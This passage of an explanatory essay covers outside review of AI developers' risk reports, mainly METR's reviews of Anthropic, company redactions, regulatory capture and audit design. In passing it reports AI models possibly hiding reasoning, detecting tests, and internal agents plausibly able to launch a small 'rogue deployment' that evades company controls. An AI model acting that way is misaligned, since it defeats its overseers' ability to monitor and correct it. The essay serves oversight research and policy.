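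METR agreed that the risk was very low, but disputed part of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might pursue a bad goal "instinctively", without reasoning about it in a way that the tests would reveal. METR also acknowledged that its methods at the time would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

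An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. Private exchanges like this improve a company's report, but readers can't see how good the original was. In its next two reviews, METR published separate assessments of the original report and the revised one, and told readers to rely on its assessment of the original.

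The next review, in March 2026, covered the risk of sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again shared an unredacted report and other materials. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to detect misaligned behaviour, because the model might have realised it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more.

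METR added that it was more confident partly because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is reasonable to use, but the company couldn't have had it when deciding whether to release the model. A reviewer's agreement a month after release therefore doesn't show that the company had good enough grounds when it released the model.

The same problem was more serious in May, when METR reviewed Anthropic's February finding of very low risk from automated research. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff about how they used the model. METR criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own research showing that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative.

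A survey of 16 people is weak evidence even when every answer is reassuring. If *n* people chosen at random all answer no, the largest share of yes answers in the whole workforce that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is

*1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

The formula gives an upper limit of 17% for 16 people and 18% for 15, so correcting the miscounted response would change little. Even so, as many as one in six staff might have answered yes. The formula also assumes that the 16 were a random sample and judged the model accurately, and METR doubted that such surveys produce accurate answers.

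METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. It was persuaded by other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key area of research.

Redactions played little part in the May review, because Anthropic had left the sensitive material out of its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and the survey without publishing them in full. METR had seen some of this material, but it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. Unlike a redaction, leaving evidence out from the start doesn't show readers that something is missing.

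### The October review and a veto that Anthropic didn't use

METR's review of the August report's misalignment section, published on 20 October, had a narrower basis. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or block it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

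A veto can mislead readers even if every published review is honest. Suppose reviewers criticised half of all risk reports and companies blocked every critical review. The public would see only favourable reviews, each stating truthfully that the company had redacted nothing. Anthropic doesn't seem to do this, since METR was able to publish its harsh review in May, but readers can't tell how many reviews a company has blocked.

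Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before that review, announced better terms for future work. The company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and could no longer veto the team's reports, though it could still require narrow redactions. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. Independent evaluators would see that information and give the public their evidence and conclusions.

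Anthropic's chief executive had proposed the arrangement in September. According to Krywko, he said that Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings simply because they were unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, was still wary and expected redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Within two months, METR published an assessment that tested this.

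### How close Anthropic was to a factor of two

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets out the differences. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

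Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess, so it wasn't false, but it was equally compatible with a factor of 1.2. A reader who followed Milgrom's reasoning and assumed the worst that a vague claim allowed would have guessed just under two and been almost exactly right. Even that reader wouldn't have known that Anthropic thought the true figure might be above two.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold at around this level of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but judged that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Readers learned this 16 weeks after 15 July. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in that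 time as it would previously have made in 32 weeks.

### METR's own estimate

On the same day, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed around 15 employees and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

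Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Anthropic also told METR when each unreleased model had become available to most of its employees. An outsider who follows only public launches can't know that staff have been using a better model for months. METR didn't request or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the scores Anthropic recorded.

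Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They based part of this judgement on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The range of results was wide:

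| Method | Rate of improvement since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about the tests' difficulty. METR said most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range is a better guide. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later increase, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

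METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that share is right, a factor of 1.9 means that AI adds 0.72 of the old pace (80% of 0.9), and that Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times the old pace without it. AI adds only 0.24 if the factor is 1.3, and 1.6 if it is 3, so the headline figure of "about twice as fast" is consistent with anything from a modest contribution by AI to a very large one.

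In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure for their own work, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the computers to run it.

### Most of the best evidence withheld

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and to say whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The report also includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

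According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors. METR did not endorse this reasoning, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions had made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

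There is a serious reason for the rule. Publishing evidence of which uses of AI speed up research most would help less careful developers as well as competent critics. But almost any good evidence about how AI speeds up research would help someone do it, so a rule that sounds narrow covers most of the evidence on this question. The company that applies the rule also profits from secrecy. McCandlish is one of the two executives who decide whether Anthropic's risk assessments are adequate.

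In September, the METR researcher Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, had argued for a much higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that outsiders should have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying, not that they have judged difficult scientific questions correctly. Readers with the evidence could form their own views and tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly. She accepted that some redactions were unavoidable. By her standard, METR's November assessment gave the public too little evidence, even though METR was open about what was missing.

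### What the public can still conclude

The public has good reason to believe that Anthropic's progress sped up. The blogger nostalgebraist points out that ordinary public scores also show Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubling in late 2025 (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024 and continued after METR's assessment).

METR's scores for unreleased models show outsiders more about the pace of AI progress than scores for public models can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic introduced its large Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models' scores make that reading hard to maintain. Because METR published these scores, outsiders could also test other explanations. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong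 redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted quite well.

The cause of the acceleration is much harder to judge from outside. Nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of improvement also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trains to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI assistants with that speedup, because they weren't good enough yet. Perhaps Anthropic gained the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

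METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But it believes AI had become the main cause by October 2026, based partly on evidence the public can't see. Future scores might help settle the question. Anthropic's faster pace should level off if the company merely caught up with a training method, but keep rising if AI is doing more and more of the research.

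Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That is possible, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Readers also can't treat the redactions as a sign of bad news, the way the hospital network can treat a vendor's silence, because Anthropic's stated reason for redacting would apply equally to evidence that AI was speeding up research a lot and to evidence that a particular method had failed.

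The public has to take METR's word for the cause, and its reasons for believing METR are the kind Hardwig described. METR had access and relevant expertise, took no fee, and has contradicted Anthropic in public. Another competent reader could strengthen those reasons by examining the unredacted assessment. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish redacted reports and give the full versions to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. A government scientist could then examine the redacted evidence and reach her own view of it, while a commentator who had read only the public version could offer just another opinion about METR.

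### Reviews of several companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. The companies also gave METR information about how they used and monitored AI. Access to the models let METR test unreleased models itself, which it didn't do in its later study of acceleration.

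METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave the project without any public announcement, so readers would not have known if a fifth company had joined, received a damning private report and left.

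METR says it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions because it wanted to keep good relations with the companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That makes the report much less useful for a benefit-risk determination, which concerns a particular company's system. Someone deciding about Meta's agents needs to know whether Meta's safeguards are weaker than the other three companies', which METR deliberately made hard to tell.

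OpenAI gives each of several reviewers a limited question. It announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. The reviewers publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The questions are narrow, as two of the projects show. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation by a team of six into whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will look for such attempts in training, tests and internal use, and will examine whether anyone would detect the reasoning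 behind them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of reviewers and the questions they would study, but concluded that OpenAI hadn't kept the pledge.

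Six people can examine a narrow question properly in four months, and readers can tell whether they answered it. But the company agrees to the scope, so it can keep reviewers away from its weakest area without redacting anything. Apollo Research obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". If it uses that right fully, readers will be able to tell which problems Apollo looked for and didn't find, and which it had no chance to look for.

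### Nobody has reviewed the benefits

All of these reviews concern risk. METR's online list of publications includes reviews of risk reports, tests of new models and attacks on monitoring systems, but no assessment of how much good a company's models do. OpenAI's reviewers are studying alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Even the ambitious audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI, but not benefits.

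Anthropic's policy also directs external reviewers towards the risk assessment and its redactions. Commentators such as Mowshowitz have criticised the benefits sections of its Risk Reports, but only from the published text. No outside party appears to have examined Anthropic's case for the benefits with access to the company's data. When METR agrees that a risk is low, it supports the risk side of Anthropic's "societal cost-benefit test", but Anthropic alone has judged the benefits and how they compare with the risks.

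Reviewers had good reasons to start with risk, where the company has more to hide. METR's staff are also experts on AI models, while estimating how many lives a model saves takes health economists and statisticians. But an overseer who relies on the existing reviews will have a much better check on the harms than on the benefits, even though predicted benefits are usually too high.

A review of benefits should be easier to publish than METR's study of acceleration. A competitor couldn't learn how to train a model from evidence that a hospital's patients did better with Claude, and Anthropic would be glad to advertise the result. The reviewer would need usage records and permission to contact customers.

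For example, a reviewer could pick 200 scientists at random from those who use Anthropic's research connections and ask what they would have used otherwise. With 200 answers, the margin of error on any percentage would be at most about 7 points. If 80% said a rival's model would have served them just as well, Anthropic could count only the remaining 20% towards its "differential impacts". The reviewer could then ask the scientists in that 20% what they had achieved.

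## How overseers come to lean towards those they oversee

An overseer can have all the evidence it needs and still interpret it too favourably to the industry. Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer's decisions are steered away from the public interest and towards that of the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery. An honest official can favour the industry because she hopes for a job in it, relies on it for information, or has come to see things as its staff do. These causes need different remedies from bribery, since a ban on gifts does nothing about an official who sincerely agrees with the vendor.

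### Money, votes and future jobs

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A political party needs votes and resources, and an industry can supply both, for example through campaign contributions or jobs for party workers. The people who bear the cost are too scattered to resist. Stigler estimated that US oil import quotas cost at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 per American, so individuals had little reason to learn about them.

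His best example concerns trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Concern for the roads can't explain that rule, because a truck does the same damage whichever stations it serves. Across the 48 states, weight limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways carried freight further and so faced less competition from trucks, and where roads were better. These three factors together accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

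*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models how an industry might win over an agency. In the model, Congress pays a company for a service without knowing how cheaply the company could provide it, and an agency investigates. The agency sometimes finds proof of the company's costs. It cannot forge proof, but like a vendor in Dye's model, it can pretend to have found nothing. A company with low costs gains if the agency keeps quiet, so it is willing to share the gain with the agency.

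Suppose an official finds a test showing that the triage tool is much worse than the vendor claims, and that hiding the test would be worth $1 million to the vendor. Favours are an inefficient way to pay someone, because they carry legal risks and the official would usually prefer cash. If a favour worth $1 to the official costs the company $(1 + λ), and the company's stake is *S*, the most the official can get is

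*S / (1 + λ)*

If λ is 1, the limit is $500,000. The official's employer could prevent the deal by offering her more than that for the proof. It could also reduce the stakes. If the hospital network paid for the tool in instalments that depended on results, hiding the test might be worth only $200,000 to the vendor, and the official could get at most $100,000. Laffont and Tirole conclude that organisations respond to the threat of capture by reducing the stakes.

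Bribes are thought to be uncommon, and the hope of a future job in the industry more pervasive. A former US assistant secretary of defence warned that officers who were too strict with contractors could damage their chances of a second career. An industry can also reward an agency by not criticising it in public.

A company may even prefer job offers to bribes. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that bribes are secret, while hiring former regulators is public, so officials still in their posts can see that the company keeps its promises. The paper finds that a blanket ban on such moves is usually less efficient than making them conditional on what the official reported. For example, an agency might let an official join a company only if she had ruled against it. A ban also makes it harder to recruit experts. Companies may hire former regulators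 for their competence, so the moves alone don't prove leniency.

### More information than anyone can read

An overseer who wants no favours can still lose control of a decision if one side supplies most of the information. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this happens when US agencies write technical rules. The law requires an agency to consider everything that interested parties submit, but doesn't limit how much they can submit. Companies can send studies, comments, memos and petitions for years. Groups with less money, such as environmental charities, can't keep up and drop out, which leaves the agency dealing with only one side.

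Suppose the triage vendor sends the network 40,000 pages. At 30 pages an hour, one person would need about eight months of full-time work to read them. The board could skip most of the material or ask the vendor which parts matter, and either way the vendor has gained influence by being thorough.

Wagner notes that information capture can happen even when officials are determined to resist it and companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone. Ethics rules therefore do little to prevent it. She proposes remedies including making participants condense what they submit and appointing advocates for groups that can't afford to take part.

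### Thinking like the industry

Officials may also adopt an industry's assumptions. Engstrom (2013) contrasts the classic theory of capture, in which some groups win because they have more at stake and organise more easily, with newer theories of "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry persuades regulators to think as it does. Kwak (2013), in the *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, writes that cultural capture can produce the same results as the traditional kind without any corruption.

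Kwak's chapter *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* argues that regulators come to lean towards those they oversee because they are more easily persuaded by people they think of as their own kind, people they look up to and people they know. An interviewee told ProMarket that, in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, people in Washington had been "blown away" by rich, powerful and clever people from Wall Street and had assumed that what they said must be true.

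Kwak found it hard to distinguish cultural capture from ideology. An official who believed in light regulation before she met a banker will make many of the same decisions as one whom bankers have won over. Capture is more likely if her views changed after she started working with the industry, or if she accepted an argument from a bank that she had rejected from a consumer group.

### What counts as proof

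People often allege capture when a regulator's decision pleases an industry. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this is far too little evidence. They compare it to convicting a son of his father's murder because the two had argued a few days earlier. The argument is a good reason to investigate the son, but it doesn't prove his guilt.

They want anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

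1. State what the public interest required, in a form that others could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

By this standard, Stigler's evidence on truck limits is suggestive but incomplete. He inferred what lawmakers had intended from who gained, and almost any rule benefits somebody. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, calls the standard exceptionally demanding and notes that the book's editors, Carpenter and Moss, admit that probably no case meets it without controversy. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest. According to Stigler, the board had not allowed any new major airline to start up since its creation in 1938. Even so, Carpenter and Moss consider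 proof of the industry's role elusive.

Capture can be weak or strong. Under weak capture, an industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. An overseer who leans slightly towards the industry may therefore still be worth having. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced the rules.

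The high standard of proof is right for accusing particular people, but it is less useful for designing a system of oversight, because Wagner's information capture can do the same damage without anyone intending it. The US rule on auditors' independence doesn't require proof of bias, and an overseer's employer shouldn't either. If someone can independently measure what the overseer is supposed to measure, the employer can find out how far the overseer leans without establishing why.

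### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting factories there to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, an auditor could serve a factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would often have cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

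The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly chose about half to stay under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
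- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000, with the average still 45,000.

Near the end, the engineers also made surprise checks at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare both groups of auditors with independent readings:

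| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old one, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and dust, while the engineers found that only 41% did. The auditors had tended to invent figures just under the limit, presumably because the regulator was unlikely to look closely at them. Some still did this under the new system.

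Several auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution when the factory hadn't hired it. The auditors' character can't explain the difference, because the people were the same. This is strong evidence that incentives matter, which bears on Rolin's question about whether to trust character or incentives.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network that several of the researchers belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty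 factories under the old system, and falls to 0.11 if the researchers cap the top 1% of readings.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had no randomised comparison for it. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Pollution is unusually easy to check, since a second person can put an instrument in the same chimney. Accurate reports would probably have changed little if the regulator had ignored them, but this regulator was willing to act, and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the study.

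In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors to factories across the state. Software now makes the matches, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can choose them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, manufacturers do some of the regulator's work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees check parts of Boeing's designs on its behalf, while Boeing pays them. In March 2017, the FAA certified the 737 MAX, which had new software called MCAS. A faulty reading from a single sensor could cause MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

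A September 2020 investigation by the Democratic majority on the US House transportation committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees who did this delegated work said they had perceived potential undue pressure. It also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

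These findings show the danger of relying on the overseen company for information. They are weaker evidence that the FAA leaned towards Boeing, because a deceived regulator may have been willing to act on the truth. The FAA's response to the first crash is more troubling. That December, it estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The estimate covered thousands of aircraft over decades, so officials may honestly have thought a second crash within months was unlikely, and an honest misjudgement would not meet Carpenter and Moss's third condition.

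The case also doesn't show that delegation is generally a mistake. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, during which flying on US airlines became very safe. Checks that delegated engineers do properly don't prompt hearings. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation in its 2020 reform but required the FAA to approve the individual employees manufacturers select.

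### Aduhelm

The most important evidence on the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm was public before the FDA decided whether to approve it. The manufacturer, Biogen, had stopped both of its main trials in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted that they would fail. After analysing more data, Biogen reported that in one trial, patients on a high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Of the eleven who answered, ten said no and one was uncertain.

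The FDA approved Aduhelm in June 2021 under a procedure called accelerated approval, which lets the agency rely on a sign that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The sign was that Aduhelm removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. At the November meeting, an FDA official had told the advisers that the agency wasn't using amyloid in this way. Three of the advisers resigned after the approval.

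In a December 2022 report, the staff of two House committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019. The FDA and Biogen also prepared a joint briefing document for the FDA's advisers, even though the FDA's own statistical reviewer thought the evidence for Biogen's drug was inadequate. An adviser reading it would have had trouble telling the FDA's view from Biogen's.

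This looks more like a shared outlook than the 737 MAX case does, since nobody needed to hide the failed trial from the FDA. But regulators often talk to applicants, and an agency is entitled to overrule its advisers. Patients' groups also campaigned hard for approval, so Biogen wasn't the only source of pressure. The amyloid theory also gained some support from a 2022 trial in which a similar drug, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27%, although the difference was small in absolute terms. That later result makes the FDA's reasoning more plausible, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence from the Aduhelm trials.

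A second judge limited the consequences of the approval. In 2022, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to cover Aduhelm only for patients in clinical trials. Medicare had taken no part in approving the drug and would have had to pay most of the bill. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024.

### Who funds, chooses and employs AI evaluators

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, the companies know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Policymakers who realise how little they know turn to the people with the most expertise, who often work for those companies.

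In interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande asked 17 experts on US AI policy how the industry exerted influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academics, nine information management, and seven the industry's status. The experts worried mainly about weak or missing regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. These were informed opinions from a small group at a time when the US had few binding AI rules to capture, so they are useful for identifying where to look for influence but not for measuring how much there was.

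In a more recent case, the research group Epoch AI faced criticism in January 2025 over OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, its test of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch had disclosed the funding only in December, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch said its contract had restricted what it could disclose, and acknowledged that it should have been more open. Nobody showed that OpenAI had misused the problems. But readers had assumed the test was independent of OpenAI, and by the standard that applies to financial auditors, even the appearance of a conflict of interest would have been a problem.

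METR avoids this by taking no fees from AI companies, but it still needs their permission to see anything that isn't public, and its wish to stay on good terms with them affected which redactions it challenged. A reviewer who takes no money can therefore still have something to lose. The reviews that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 differ from Gujarat's reformed audits in other ways too:

| Feature | Gujarat's reformed audits | Anthropic's and OpenAI's outside reviews |
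|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | Chance | The company, by agreement with the reviewer |
| What a harsh report could cost the reviewer | Nothing from the factory | Future access |
| Who checks the reviewer's work | Engineers, who repeat a fifth of the readings | Nobody routinely |
| Reward for accuracy | A bonus | Reputation |

METR's record suggests that reputation matters a lot. METR severely criticised Anthropic's evidence in May 2026, and Anthropic gave it deeper access a few months later. A company gains something from its reviewer's criticism if it wants people to believe the reviewer. That incentive would be weaker if a review threatened to stop a profitable release. None of METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports has done so, because METR agreed each time that the risks were low.

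Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small pool. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute. This overlap is hard to avoid because people learn to test the most capable models mainly by working on them. It also fosters the shared identity and relationships that Kwak describes. No study yet shows whether evaluators who used to work at a company are easier on it or harder to fool.

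Lawmakers are considering several kinds of outside assessment, including private organisations that would certify AI models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, companies will hire their own auditors. If developers hire their own certifiers too, they will recreate the market in which Gujarat's auditors invented their readings.

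Parts of the Gujarat reform would transfer easily to AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign reviewers at random from those without a conflict of interest. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests. This would work well for a model's score on a fixed set of questions, but less well for a judgement such as how much AI has sped up a company's research, on which two honest teams could easily disagree.

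### The pressure to refuse

Some pressures push overseers the other way, since people blame officials more for visible harms than for lost benefits. Let *v* be the blame an official expects for approving a bad product and *m* the blame for refusing a good one. If she wants to avoid blame, she will approve only if the probability that the product is good is greater than

*v / (v + m)*

If an overseer expects nine times as much blame for a bad approval as for a bad refusal, she needs to be 90% sure a tool is beneficial before she approves it. Suppose a triage tool has an 80% chance of saving a net 30 lives a year and a 20% chance of causing a net 30 deaths a year. She would refuse it, even though it would save 18 lives a year on average.

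Her strictness does some good, because it gives the vendor a reason to run a better trial, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory. But if a better trial is impossible or too expensive, patients lose the tool.

The people who lose from a refusal sometimes organise. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Four years later, the agency introduced accelerated approval, which helped get HIV drugs to patients sooner. The FDA later used the same procedure to approve Aduhelm.

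*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that capture by AI companies is only one danger of a central AI regulator. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, whose incomes AI could threaten, might also organise to press the regulator to refuse systems that would benefit the public.

Laffont and Tirole find that the distortions caused by several interest groups can add up, so pressure to approve and pressure to refuse may not cancel out. A regulator might give an established AI company the benefit of the doubt because its officials know the company's staff, and apply all of its caution to a newcomer. The public would then get too little protection from the established company and too little benefit from the newcomer.

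Overseers learn through contact with companies, so keeping them away would be a poor solution. METR could assess Anthropic's unreleased models only because the company shared data and let it interview staff. Gujarat's auditors still spent about three days a year at each factory after the reform. A reviewer could likewise work inside an AI company for months if someone other than the company chose the reviewer and a second team repeated part of the work.

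## Fixing the success criteria before the results are known

Even an auditor with no reason to please the deployer needs a standard to judge the results against. If nobody sets one before the results arrive, the deployer can propose one it already knows its product meets. The usual remedy is pre-registration, which means publishing a dated record of the outcomes to be measured, the comparisons and the pass marks before anyone knows the results.

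### A registration for the triage tool

Suppose the vendor and the hospital network agree to try the triage tool for a year. Before the first patient arrives, they publish this:

| What they fix | What they write down |
|---|---|
| Population | Everyone who arrives at the network's emergency departments, including children, because staff will use the tool on them |
| Comparator | Ordinary triage, with the price of the tool spent on extra night nurses. A random draw decides which weeks use the tool and which use the extra nurses |
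| Main benefit | The share of patients with a heart attack, stroke or blood infection who start treatment within an hour |
| Main harms | The share of those patients who wait more than two hours, and deaths to which a wrong ranking may have contributed |
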